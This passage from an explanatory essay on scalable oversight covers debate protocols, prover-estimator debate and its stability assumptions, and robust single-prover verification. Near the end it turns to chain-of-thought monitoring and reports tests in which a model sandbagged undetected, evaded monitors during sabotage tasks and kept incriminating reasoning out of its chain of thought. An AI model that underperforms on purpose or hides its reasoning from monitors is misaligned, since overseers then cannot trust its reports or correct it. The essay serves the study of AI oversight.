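Debate avoids this problem by using a second system to find the false step. Suppose the prover again claims that f is +1 on five inputs, three among the first four and two among the last four. The opponent disputes the second count. The prover must then split that count, and claims one +1 among inputs 5 and 6 and one among inputs 7 and 8. The opponent disputes the claim about 5 and 6, and the prover says that the +1 is on input 5. The judge checks that single label, which can come from a formula or a person.

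*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems through debate, and proves that with optimal play, debates before a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE. In one example, the debaters dispute the number of primes below 2^n. After they halve the range n times, the judge only has to test whether one number is prime. But the opponent has to know which half's count is false, and the fastest method the paper cites for counting primes takes exponential time in n.

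Optimal play may therefore require far more computing power than any real system has. Irving and colleagues also rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and say that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. In their only experiment, debating agents chose which pixels of a handwritten digit to reveal, which raised the accuracy of a classifier that saw six pixels from 59.4% to 88.9%.

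In the 2023 protocols by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest protocol, one debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to one step, and the judge checks that step. With *cross-examination*, the judge can question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other, and the number of human judgements does not depend on the length of the computation.

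These results assume that people could check the whole written argument if they had enough time, and that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately. If the judgements vary at random, the theorem also requires that changing the probability of each judgement by at most some amount changes the probability of the final answer by at most K times that amount. The number of judgements then grows with K². The constants are large enough that, even for K = 1, the printed protocol requires about 20 million judgements to settle one disputed step.

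A written argument may be too long to produce in full. Debaters can instead repeatedly split claims into smaller ones, but a dishonest prover can then hide an error where neither side can find it. Suppose the prover claims that a product of two large primes is prime. It divides the possible factors into intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, so both debaters know that one of these claims is false. But the opponent can't identify the false claim without factoring the number, which is believed to be infeasible.

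In the prover-estimator debate described earlier, Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the opponent respond with probabilities instead of locating the error. Their protocol guarantees that an honest prover can win if it can answer every smaller claim and its argument is *ρ-stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated.

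For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works and the conclusion follows the majority, the argument is 4-stable. An argument whose 100 steps must all be correct is only 100-stable, because one error at a random step overturns the conclusion but affects each step with probability only 1/100. An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem incorrect. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who co-wrote the revised version, found and corrected the error.

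Only the honest prover's guarantee requires these assumptions. A sufficiently large estimator can limit any prover's reward from false answers, even if the argument is unstable. However, a prover with a correct but unstable argument may lose.

The protocol is intended for training, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that at equilibrium the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 - 5ε, which is 90% for ε = 0.02. But with that ε, ρ = 4 and five levels of splitting, each of the two assumptions must hold on all but about five questions in a million, and the bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of about 42 billion.

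Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two equally capable systems, one of them truthful. They return to a single prover and ask when it can prove the result of a computation that uses human judgements. It cannot do so in general. If the result is the exclusive-or of 10,000 unpredictable judgements, one false judgement reverses it, so the verifier would have to check them all, whereas an opponent in a debate could point to the false one.

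A single prover is enough if the result is *robust*, meaning that it stays the same when a small fraction of the judgements change. If that fraction is 1%, a prover must falsify more than 1% of the judgements to reverse the result, and a check of 459 random judgements finds a false one with probability above 99%, however many there are in total. Later questions may depend on earlier answers, so the verifier must also make sure that the prover asked the right questions. Chen and colleagues therefore have the prover commit to all the questions and answers in advance.

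### Looking inside the system

A formal proof removes the need to trust the system that wrote it. If a verifier checks every line correctly, only valid proofs pass, so the claims they prove follow from the axioms. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and using prover-estimator debate for less precise ones. The two methods complement each other because long proofs tend to be unstable arguments.

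Access to code can help even when no proof is available. In the eight-input example, one passing system flips a coin on questions 7 and 8. Neither overseer can detect this from its answers, but both can see it in its code. The system that gives the opposite answers to 7 and 8 must contain a rule that separates the two questions. Overseers who read the code cannot tell that the rule is backwards, but they learn which questions to investigate.

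Reading code also takes computing power. An overseer 5,000 times smaller than the system cannot read all of it, and a neural network's weights are much harder to interpret than a short list of rules.

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Overseers can search this text for mistakes or signs of harmful intent. However, the text is also part of the model's output, and it is reliable evidence of how the model reached an answer only if the answer depends on the reasoning in the text.

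OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In adversarial tests, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes evade monitors during sabotage tasks.

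These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and in its other evaluations Astra violated security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

Future model designs may make this more urgent. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of their computation without writing it down. Several safety experts told the magazine they were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque.
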